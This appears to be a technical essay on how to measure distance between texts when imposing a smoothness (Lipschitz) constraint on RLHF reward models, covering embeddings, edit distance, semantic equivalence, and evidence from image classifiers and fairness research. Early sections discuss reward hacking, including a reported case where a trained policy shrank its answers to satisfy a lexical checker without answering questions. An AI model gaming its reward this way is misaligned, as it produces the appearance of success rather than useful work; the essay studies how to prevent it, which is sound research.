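# Choosing the distance between texts for a smoothness constraint on a reward model

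## Reward models, smoothness and three ways to measure distance between texts

A reward model maps a prompt and a response to one number, the score. Developers use the scores to train a language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several responses, because people cannot grade every response that a training run produces. A smoothness constraint on the reward model, also called a Lipschitz constraint, limits how much the scores of two similar responses can differ. The constraint is undefined until someone chooses how to measure similarity between texts. The three main candidates are norms on embeddings (the vectors that represent text inside a neural network), edit distance and semantic equivalence.

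### Training a reward model, and training against it

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model produces two responses to a prompt x and a human annotator picks the better one. Each comparison gives a triple of the prompt x, the winning response y_w and the losing response y_l.

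To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any real number. The probability that y_w wins is then

P(y_w beats y_l) = e^r(x,y_w) / (e^r(x,y_w) + e^r(x,y_l)) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

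where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the collected triples.

Only score differences enter this loss, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Each difference corresponds to a predicted win rate: 73% for a difference of 1, 88% for 2, and 52.5% for 0.1.

Once the reward model exists, developers optimize the policy π to maximize

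E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term, weighted by β, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Ono and colleagues use the Dr.GRPO algorithm, which samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each. Training then makes responses that scored above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. Here too, scores affect training only through differences between responses to the same prompt, so a smoothness constraint should limit those differences.

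The reward model is a proxy for the true reward, which is a response's actual value by the standard the model is meant to capture. Reward hacking is a rise in the model's score without a matching rise in the true reward. (Some definitions are narrower, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), cites one that requires the true reward to fall.) The usual explanation for reward hacking is that optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are least reliable.

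*LIFT* (2026) reports a crude case of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, was trained with rewards from a program that checks lexical instructions such as "include quotes within quotes, three levels deep". The program gives 1.0 to a response that satisfies every such instruction and 1/256 to any other, and it never checks whether the response answers the question. Median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 by training step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words.

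That checker shares two failures with learned reward models, though it is not learned itself. The first is oversensitivity, which means giving different scores to responses of equal true reward. A good answer that lacks one quotation mark can drop from 1.0 to 1/256, even though it is practically as good as the complete one. The second is excessive invariance, which means giving nearly equal scores to responses whose true reward differs. A proper answer and a heap of quotation marks can both score 1.0. A smoothness constraint limits oversensitivity but does nothing against excessive invariance, since a function that gives every text the same score is perfectly smooth.

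### The Lipschitz condition

A reward model r satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L under a distance d if, for every prompt x and every two responses y and y',

|r(x,y) − r(x,y')| ≤ L · d(y,y').

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that satisfies the smoothness condition. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the condition keeps the predicted probability that y beats y' between σ(−L·d) and σ(L·d). If L·d is 0.1, the model can give neither response more than a 52.5% chance of winning.

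Work on neural networks mostly fixes the distance d in advance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines Lipschitz continuity for vectors, with Euclidean distance as the default. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant is then the maximum length of its gradient, which engineers can compute and penalize. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition for any two metric spaces, and measures the distance between two states of a robot as the number of time steps between them, however far the robot has moved.

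A metric is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality d(y,y'') ≤ d(y,y') + d(y',y''), and is zero only between a text and itself. A pseudometric can also be zero between two different texts. In that case the right-hand side of the Lipschitz condition is zero whatever L is, so the reward model has to give both texts the same score.

"Smoothness" has other meanings in related work. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalizes changes in score from one token (a word or word piece) to the next within a single response. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) steers training towards regions where the objective is flat in the language model's parameters. Neither method compares alternative responses, so neither needs a distance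 between them.

### Why text forces a choice

Every reward model on text, however erratic, is Lipschitz under every metric, because a policy with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many responses. Any two different responses are a positive distance apart, so the ratio |r(x,y) − r(x,y')| / d(y,y') is finite. There are finitely many such ratios, so the largest is a valid Lipschitz constant L.

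The claim that a reward model is Lipschitz means nothing without a specified distance d and a value for L. Suppose scores run from −10 to 10 and d counts token edits, so that different texts are at least 1 apart. Then every reward model satisfies the constraint with L = 20, because no two scores differ by more than 20. With L = 0.1, one token edit can change the score by at most 0.1, but 200 edits can still move it across the whole range. The value of L also depends on the unit of d, since halving every distance and doubling L leaves the constraint unchanged.

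The standard architecture shows how cheaply the property can come. Many reward models compute r = w·h + b, where h is a vector that the network extracts from the prompt and response, and w and b are learned parameters. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

|r(x,y) − r(x,y')| = |w·(h − h')| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h − h'‖.

Any model of this design is Lipschitz in the norm on h, with a constant of at most ‖w‖, even without an added constraint. If the last step is a small neural network instead, as described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a similar bound holds with the product of its layers' constants. These bounds are not very reassuring, because they still permit a large jump in the score if changing one word moves h a long way.

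Pseudometrics are the exception to the finiteness argument. Under a pseudometric, a scoring function on a finite set of texts is Lipschitz for some L exactly when it gives equal scores to any two texts at distance zero. This condition restricts the function even if no L is specified.

### The three candidates

Suppose a user asks about a mushroom, and consider three responses: "It is safe to eat", "It is unsafe to eat" and "You can eat it without risk".

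**Embedding norms.** The distance is the length of the difference between the vectors that represent two texts, and a lot depends on which vectors.

- *Input tokens.* A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, so a response becomes a sequence of vectors that one can compare position by position. Say "safe" has the vector (1, 0) and "unsafe" has (0.8, 0.6); real ones have hundreds or thousands of entries. The first two responses match everywhere else, so their distance is √(0.2² + 0.6²), about 0.63. The third response has a different length, and comparing it takes some convention for padding or alignment.
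- *Hidden states.* These are the vectors that the network computes in its later layers, and each depends on the preceding text as well as on its own token. The vector h above is an example. If h is (2, 1) for "It is safe to eat" and (2, 4) for "It is unsafe to eat", their distance is 3. A different network, or the same one after more training, would give a different distance for the same two sentences.
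- *Whole-sentence vectors.* An encoder turns each text into a single vector, so texts of any length are comparable. If the first response maps to (3, 1) and the third to (3, 1.2), their distance is 0.2. Two different texts can share a vector, in which case the distance is only a pseudometric.

**Edit distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. "It is safe to eat" and "It is unsafe to eat" are one edit apart in words and two in characters. Their distance in tokens depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "unsafe". "It is safe to eat" and "You can eat it without risk" are six edits apart in words. Edit distance is a metric and requires no neural network.

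**Semantic equivalence** assigns distance zero to texts with the same meaning. The first and third responses are at distance zero, and the second is at some positive distance from both. The simplest version sets every positive distance to 1, while a finer version requires deciding how far apart two meanings are. By the triangle inequality, if y means the same as y', and y' the same as y'', then y and y'' must also be at distance zero, so a chain of near-paraphrases that slowly drifts in meaning would collapse into one class.

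Edit distance places a text closer to a slightly edited version that reverses its meaning than to a paraphrase in different words. Semantic equivalence reverses this order. Which order suits a reward model depends on how the true reward behaves. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports training reward models with all three notions of distance, using shifts of the token embeddings inside a small Euclidean ball, character and word edits, and paraphrases written by a language model. The penalties discourage bad behaviour on the examples included in training, but they do not establish a Lipschitz constant over all texts.

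### History: where the constraint came from

The constraint entered this line of work through generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces samples and a second network learns to tell them from real data. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, called their version of the second network a critic and took the Lipschitz condition from a theorem about the Wasserstein-1 distance. This distance is the smallest total of mass times distance travelled needed to move the probability mass of one distribution onto another. By the theorem, it equals the largest difference in average score that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can give the two distributions, so the constraint was part of the definition of what they wanted to estimate. Their inputs were images, which are lists of pixel values, so they could use a Euclidean norm. They enforced the condition by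 clamping every weight of the critic to a small interval, and called this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint".

Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced the clamping with a gradient penalty, which adds 10·(‖∇D‖ − 1)² to the loss of the critic D at random points on straight lines between real and generated samples. They also tried it on text, 32 characters at a time. They encoded each real character as a vector with a single 1 in it and let the generator output blends of characters, which made it possible to compute gradients and draw straight lines between samples. Most points on a line between two texts are not texts. The samples had frequent spelling errors, and the team left open whether the method would scale beyond a toy model.

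Researchers in adversarial imitation learning applied the idea to rewards. An agent learns from an expert's demonstrations while a discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's, and the discriminator's output serves as the agent's reward. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested this on simulated robots, whose states and actions are again lists of numbers. When the agent learned from stored past experience (off-policy), it came near the expert's level with a gradient penalty but collected almost no reward without one. They attribute the failure to narrow peaks in the learned reward. The agent updates its estimates of long-term value partly from its own other estimates, peaks in the reward become peaks in those estimates, and the policy overfits to them.

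When the agent learned only from fresh experience (on-policy), it reached peak performance without the penalty, and did so sooner in two of the environments. Blondé and colleagues also report that a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents found that ordinary regularizers such as dropout and weight decay often did about as well. Dr.GRPO scores fresh samples against their group mean and keeps no value estimates of that kind, so it resembles the on-policy case, where the evidence for the constraint is much weaker.

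A Lipschitz constraint is still appealing because language-model training now has its own versions of the same contest. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the policy trains for high scores while the reward model trains to score the policy's responses low. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator alongside the language model to separate correct model outputs from human-written references. Because a discriminator that gets too far ahead is a known hazard in such set-ups, the method updates it only when its accuracy falls below a threshold. A Lipschitz constraint with constant L would limit the scores directly. A response at distance d from a human reference could score at most L·d below it, however well the discriminator told them apart. Researchers still use such penalties where states are vectors, which, unlike text, have a built-in distance. For example,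 *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) pushes the ratio of reward difference to Euclidean distance towards 1 across neighbouring states.

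## First test: is the true reward smooth under the distance?

A Lipschitz constraint only makes sense if close responses have similar value, so the first test of a distance is whether the true reward would satisfy the constraint. If the true reward differs between two close responses by more than the constraint allows, any reward model that obeys the constraint will underestimate the difference.

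### What a good distance keeps apart

A good distance places responses of different value far apart and responses of equal value close together. Distances and values come in degrees, but the extreme cases are enough to show what can go wrong.

| | Same true reward | Different true reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Close** | Good: the scores have to be nearly equal, and they should be. | Bad: the scores have to be nearly equal, and they shouldn't be. The error is excessive invariance. |
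| **Far** | Bad: the scores can differ widely, and they shouldn't. The error is oversensitivity. | Good: the scores can differ widely, as they may need to. |

The worse of the two bad cells is the close pair with different true rewards, because the constraint rules out the correct scores and makes an error unavoidable. For a far pair with equal true rewards, the constraint allows the scores to differ by up to L·d, which is the slack. The reward model may still learn from its training data to score the two responses equally, but the constraint doesn't help it do so.

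Different answers to the same prompt often have exactly equal value. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", for which a singles champion and a doubles champion are equally good answers. The paper reports that many popular reward models give different scores to such equally good answers.

### The smallest workable L

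Write r* for the true reward, and suppose that a reward model gets every difference between responses right, so that r(x,y) − r(x,y') = r*(x,y) − r*(x,y'). If the model also satisfies the Lipschitz condition, then |r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')| ≤ L · d(y,y'). Dividing by the distance gives

L ≥ |r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')| / d(y,y')

for every pair of responses at a positive distance. The pair with the largest ratio sets the bound, and that ratio is the Lipschitz constant of the true reward itself. (Any proof that assumes a Lipschitz true reward therefore needs an L at least this large.) If two responses are at distance zero and differ in true reward, no L works. If L is too small for some pair, the model has to get that pair's difference wrong by at least |r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')| − L·d(y,y').

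Take the prompt "What is 17 + 26?" and three responses:

- A: "The answer is 43"
- B: "The answer is 48"
- C: "17 plus 26 comes to 43"

Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 1. The embedding distances below are made up, to represent an encoder that mostly registers wording.

| Distance | A to B | A to C | B to C | Least workable L | Slack between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
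| Embedding distance (made up) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Meaning distance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing A into B takes one substitution. Changing A into C takes three substitutions and two insertions, since only "43" stays the same. Under edit distance, L must be at least 1/1 = 1 for A and B but only 1/6 for B and C, so the smallest L that works is 1. At that value, the scores of A and C can differ by up to 1 · 5 = 5. Under the embedding distance, L must be at least 1/0.1 = 10 for A and B, and at L = 10 the scores of A and C can differ by up to 10 · 0.6 = 6.

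The values of L, 1 for edit distance and 10 for the embedding, are in different units, so the smaller value is not a reason to prefer edit distance. The slacks are comparable because both are in units of score, and both are far too large. A constraint loose enough to permit the correct scores also lets a model score one right answer 5 or 6 points above another, when a right and a wrong answer should differ by 1.

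A developer might respond by lowering L. With L = 0.2 under edit distance, the scores of A and B can differ by at most 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model can then give the right answer at most a 55% chance of beating the wrong one, compared with 73% for the true difference of 1. The scores of A and C can still differ by 0.2 · 5 = 1. Scores of 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 1 for C therefore satisfy the constraint, even though they rank B, which is wrong, above A, which is right.

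An L below the bound may still be usable if all the scores can shrink together. Scores of 0.2, 0 and 0.2 also satisfy the constraint, and they rank the responses correctly, which is all that matters for picking the best of several. In policy training, smaller score differences weaken the reward's push relative to the Kullback-Leibler penalty, but a developer could offset this by lowering β. However, lowering L reduces all the allowed differences by the same factor. Edit distance still allows A and C to differ five times as much as A and B, and the made-up embedding allows six times as much, so changing that ratio requires a different distance.

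The same goes for the unit of the true reward. If people preferred 43 to 48 in 99% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry difference would be ln 99, or about 4.6. The smallest workable L under edit distance would then be 4.6 and the slack about 23, again five times the reward difference between the right and wrong answers.

Developers can run this test before they train anything, on prompts where they can check the answers, such as arithmetic or code. They would pair each correct response with a minimally corrupted version and with a reworded one. The largest ratio of value difference to distance among the corrupted pairs gives an L, and multiplying this L by the distance of each reworded pair gives the slack for that pair. This L is only a lower bound, because an untested pair could require a larger one.

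### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Researchers first described this trade-off for image classifiers. Work on their reliability had mostly dealt with oversensitivity, where a change too slight to matter to a person flips the classifier's label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, drew attention to the opposite failure. They built a network whose full output determines the input image, so it can be run in reverse. The classifier uses only the class scores, which are part of that output. They combined the class scores of one image with the rest of the output from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image but received exactly the first one's scores on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

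The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones, and a similar attack also worked on a standard network. Neither network had a smoothness constraint, so excessive invariance can arise without one. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this invariance to the standard training loss, which does not push a classifier to use more features than it needs to predict the labels.

A year later, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued that training a classifier to ignore small changes, for instance with a smoothness constraint that limits its Lipschitz constant, can make excessive invariance worse. One of their examples is a classifier of handwritten digits that first rounds every pixel to black or white. It ignores most changes of less than half the brightness range, but it also can't tell apart two images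 that round to the same pattern, even if a person reads one as a 1 and the other as a 4.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) ran the fuller experiment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They used two distances. One counts the changed pixels, much as edit distance counts changed words. The other is the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test images, a program searched shifted, rotated and resized training images of other digits for a close match, then altered the test image to look more like it. One team member also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

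When the distance was the number of changed pixels, 55 of the 100 automatic alterations succeeded, and the successful ones changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether classifiers also switched to the new label that people gave.

| Classifier | Agreement with people, pixel-count alterations | Agreement with people, alterations up to 0.4 per pixel |
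|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 51% |
| Five trained or designed for robustness | 27% to 58% | 8% to 27% |

All six classifiers scored 99% on unaltered digits, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the difference. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the standard data, which contain almost no close pairs with different labels. The same problem in a reward model could go unnoticed if the preference data contain few pairs like A and B.

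The most instructive case is a classifier that provably keeps the correct label for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic alterations of that size, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade alterations, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct but used the wrong distance, since a change of that size can alter the label people give. A certified Lipschitz constant for a reward model would be open to the same criticism.

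Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. Edit distance is not aligned on the arithmetic prompt, because A is 1 from the wrong answer B and 5 from the right answer C. Suppose someone trains a classifier to give one label to everything within some radius of A. The radius must be at least 5 to include C, but any radius of 1 or more also includes B.

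A Lipschitz constraint has no fixed radius, and it is less restrictive in one respect, because a model with L = 1 under edit distance can still score all three responses correctly. But to guarantee that A and C score within 0.1 of each other, L has to be 0.02, and then the scores of A and B can't differ by more than 0.02.

In the experiments, even a cautious radius did not avoid the problem. Classifiers trained to tolerate changes below 0.1 agreed with people less than an ordinary classifier did, and agreement fell further as the tolerated changes grew. Adding small rotations and shifts, which preserve the digit, to the training raised agreement, but classifiers trained to tolerate large changes still agreed with people less than the ordinary one did.

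### What has turned up in text

The clearest evidence of the same trade-off in text comes from Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, while randomly replacing words with near neighbours in a space of word embeddings. They then attacked it in two ways. Synonym swaps tried to change its answer when the correct answer stayed the same, and swaps of a single word for its antonym tried to leave its answer unchanged when the correct one had changed. The training cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a related model, it rose from 56% to 67%. (Some antonym swaps don't alter the correct answer, so these rates are approximate.)

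Chen and colleagues also tried changing the distance. They added a loss that pulls a sentence and its synonym version together inside the model and pushes the antonym version away. Against BERT, synonym attacks then succeeded 26% of the time and antonym attacks 34%, compared with 37% and 57% after normal training, with no loss of accuracy. However, synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as after the one-sided training.

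A model that makes fewer errors of one kind doesn't always make more of the other, either. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that score how well a caption fits an image, using paraphrased captions and captions with a changed meaning. Models in the CLIP family did well on both tests, while the SigLIP models did badly on both.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models that grade mathematical solutions step by step. Rewording a solution or changing its verbosity moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. When they attached solutions to unrelated questions, one model, Skywork, typically cut the score by about 0.8, but the other, Qwen, mostly left it high. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen penalized some solutions heavily but gave many others nearly the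 same score as before. A developer who tested only paraphrases would have missed Qwen's failures. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests for both kinds of error, which *RightDiff* (2026) describes as "insensitivity to subtle content differences and susceptibility to stylistic bias".

None of these experiments put a Lipschitz constraint on a reward model. Chen and colleagues come closest, because their synonym training is a way of imposing smoothness under an embedding distance. Their results were what we would expect from the table of close and far pairs.

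### Individual fairness: a precedent

Research on fairness has been stuck on the choice of distance for more than a decade. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, set out to formalize the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. One of their examples is a company that uses tracking data to decide which credit cards to show to visitors to its website. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it has to satisfy

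D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x,y)

for any two people x and y, where D measures the difference between two distributions and d measures how different the people are for the task at hand. This is a Lipschitz condition with L = 1.

Treating everyone identically satisfies this condition, so Dwork and colleagues added a separate measure of usefulness. Given the distance d, finding the most useful fair classifier is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But they called justifying access to d "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They wanted d to capture the truth about who is similar or, failing that, society's best approximation, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organization might supply it.

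Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that individual fairness needs a task-specific metric and that this need "has prevented its use in practice". Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe the metric as the bottleneck. Most of the progress has come from asking people easier questions. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts struggle to judge how similar two people are, but can more easily judge which people are equally deserving. Olson and colleagues ask whether person i is more similar to j or to k. They assume that the answers follow a Bradley-Terry model with squared distances in place of scores, and fit a distance of the form √((x − x')ᵀK(x − x')), where x and x' are vectors that describe two people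 and the matrix K sets how much each direction counts. They prove that their estimate of K approaches the true one as the number of people grows. This guarantee depends on the true distance having this form, which is a strong assumption for text.

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) tried to learn a similarity measure for text to use in training a classifier of toxic comments. They generated pairs of comments that differ in the demographic group they mention, and asked people whether both comments in each pair deserve the same treatment. People said yes for about 79% of the pairs in a test sample. The rest included some pairs that differ by only one word. For example, replacing "boys" with "Hindus" in a remark about going fishing can turn it into mockery.

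Dorner and colleagues trained a model on 5,490 labelled pairs to predict these judgments. Its balanced accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. At that setting, it identified fewer than half of the pairs that people wanted treated differently, which are the pairs that cause excessive invariance.

They also measured what happens when such pairs get into the constraint. Their toxicity classifier had a balanced accuracy of 85.9% when they penalized it for scoring the two comments in a generated pair differently. When they added 10,000 random pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, marked as similar, accuracy fell to 71.1%. Accuracy varied a lot over five training runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Filtering the pairs with the learned similarity model raised accuracy to 79.3%. On the pairs that people had judged similar, the classifier's consistency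 was 97.8% with the bad pairs and 96.5% without them, so checking consistency alone would have missed the drop in accuracy.

### The distance that the true reward defines

There is an ideal answer to all this, which is to measure the distance between two responses by the difference in their true rewards:

d*(y,y') = |r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')|.

The distance d* is a pseudometric because equally good responses are at distance zero, however differently they read. The true reward satisfies the Lipschitz condition under d* with L = 1, and the condition forces equally good responses to have equal rewards. In the arithmetic example d* coincides with the meaning distance, but in general it doesn't. For example, the names of the two Wimbledon champions have different meanings, but d* puts them at distance zero. Even d* would not replace preference data, since −r*, which ranks everything backwards, also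 satisfies the constraint.

Dwork and colleagues, who also wrote d* for the unknown right metric, proposed a way to measure how far a candidate d is from it. They take the larger of d/d* and d*/d for each pair, and then the largest of these ratios over all pairs. (Such ratios, called comparison constants, also determine whether smoothness under one distance carries over to another.) If the largest ratio is C, then L = C is workable, and the scores of two responses whose true rewards differ by δ can differ by at most C²·δ. Edit distance has no finite C on the arithmetic prompt, because responses A and C are 5 apart under d and 0 apart under d*. If any two different responses have equal value, no distance that separates all different texts has a finite C.

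Finding d* is as hard as learning the true reward, because knowing one amounts to knowing the other. Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, we could classify every input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example, so building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task. A similar argument works for rewards. If we take two responses of different value and place the worse one at 0 on a line and the better one at their distance under d*, then the distances from any third response to these two determine its position on the line. That position is its true reward, up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. So d* already contains every judgment that the reward model was supposed to learn, except which of the first two responses is better.

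## Norms on token embeddings and hidden states

Developers cannot compute d*, so they need a distance that they can compute. Embedding norms are the most convenient choice, because a reward model already turns every response into vectors and its score is a differentiable function of those vectors. Methods that researchers developed for images apply almost unchanged. But real responses are isolated points in the space of vectors, and the vectors in later layers change as the reward model trains. A constraint can therefore hold exactly and still restrict the scores of real text very little.

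Write E for the sequence of input embeddings e_1, …, e_n of a response, and r(E) for its score on a fixed prompt. The usual distance between two responses of equal length is

‖E − E'‖ = √(‖e_1 − e'_1‖² + … + ‖e_n − e'_n‖²).

Substituting one token changes only one term of this sum, but inserting one can change nearly all of them, because it shifts the position of every later token. Adding "Well," to the start of a response can therefore produce a text about as far from the original as an unrelated response would be.

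### Gradient penalties, small balls and layer bounds

A gradient penalty limits the Lipschitz constant through the length of the gradient ∇r, which training tries to keep at or below L:

1. Look up the embeddings of the winning and losing responses and compute both scores.
2. Compute the gradient of each score with respect to the embeddings, not the weights.
3. For each response, add λ·max(0, ‖∇r(E)‖ − L)² to the Bradley-Terry loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
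4. Update the weights to reduce the total. This requires differentiating a gradient, so it is slower than an ordinary update.

The penalty applies only at the points where training computes it, so the gradient can be small at both E and E' even if the reward changes sharply between them. Penalizing the gradient at random points on the line from E to E', as Gulrajani and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

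Another approach is to train against the worst shift of the embeddings within a small ball of radius ε. For a preference pair, the training minimizes the average of

max −log σ(r(E_w + δ_w) − r(E_l + δ_l)), over all shifts with ‖δ_w‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ_l‖ ≤ ε.

The worst shifts lower the winner's score and raise the loser's. Projected gradient descent searches for them in small steps. For the winner, each step is

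δ_w ← Π(δ_w − α · ∇r(E_w + δ_w) / ‖∇r(E_w + δ_w)‖),

where α is the step size. The projection Π leaves a shift alone if its length is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks it to length ε. For the loser, the minus sign becomes a plus. After a few steps, the developer updates the weights using the shifted pair.

In a small enough ball, the score is nearly linear, so the worst shift changes it by about ε·‖∇r‖. Suppose the winner leads by 1, ε is 0.1 and both gradients have length 2. The worst shifts then cut the lead to about 0.6, and the model can restore the lead by shortening the gradients. Ball training is therefore close to a gradient penalty. It doesn't provide a guarantee either. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the search may miss the worst shift, so the loss that training minimizes is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

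A guaranteed bound on the network's Lipschitz constant has to come from its weights. If the layers have Lipschitz constants L_1, L_2, and so on, the network's constant is at most their product. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The usual activation functions have constants of about 1. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which changes the layer's constant from L to at most 1 + L.

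Brau and colleagues describe several ways to control the spectral norms. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pushes every stretch factor towards 1 but doesn't guarantee that it reaches 1. Dividing W by its spectral norm, or using an optimizer that only moves between orthogonal matrices, keeps the largest factor at 1 throughout training. If the resulting reward model has constant L and scores one response Δ above another, shifting each response by less than Δ/(2L) can't reverse their order. With Δ = 1 and L = 10, that limit is 0.05. This guarantee applies to wrong rankings as well as right ones.

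The product can also be far above the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 · 2 = 4. After 24 such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion. Ordinary training makes the bound even larger because nothing keeps the spectral norms small. *Musec* (2026) reports norms of 300 to 400 in a language model trained at a high learning rate with the Muon optimizer, and below 10 when the optimizer clipped its updates.

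### Attention and the length of a response

Most reward models are transformers, so a layer-by-layer bound needs a constant for self-attention. Self-attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it attends to, then multiplies the result by a learned matrix V. Position i gives position j a weight proportional to exp(x_iᵀAx_j), where A is also a learned matrix.

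Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Three one-dimensional tokens at 0, t and −t, with A and V set to 1, show why. The token at 0 weights all three positions equally, so its output is their mean, 0. If it moves slightly towards t, some of its weight shifts from −t to t. At 0, the derivative of its output with respect to its own position is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no finite L works for every t.

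Real inputs are bounded, however, because there are only finitely many of them, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out. Normalization layers also limit the length of the vectors that reach attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out what happens in that case. If no token vector is longer than R, the constant for n tokens is at most

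√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

for masked attention, in which each position sees only itself and earlier ones. Most current language models use this kind. The bound grows like √n, and Castin and colleagues show that inputs exist which reach this rate at realistic lengths. The reason is that many positions can attend mainly to the same token. If that token's vector moves by a small amount, around n output vectors all move by a similar amount, and the length of the combined change is about √n times as large.

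They then measured the constant near real text, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly like n^(1/4). In the trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer passages produced token vectors with larger norms.

These rates compound over a deep network. Going from 100 to 1,600 tokens multiplies √n by 4 and n^(1/4) by 2. If the slower trend continued to that length, a doubling in each of 32 attention layers could multiply a product bound by up to 2³², about 4 billion. If a developer sets one L for all lengths, an architecture that guarantees it for the longest responses will restrict short ones much more than necessary. Castin and colleagues warn that dividing attention by a bound that covers every length would cause a "dramatic loss of expressive power" on short sequences.

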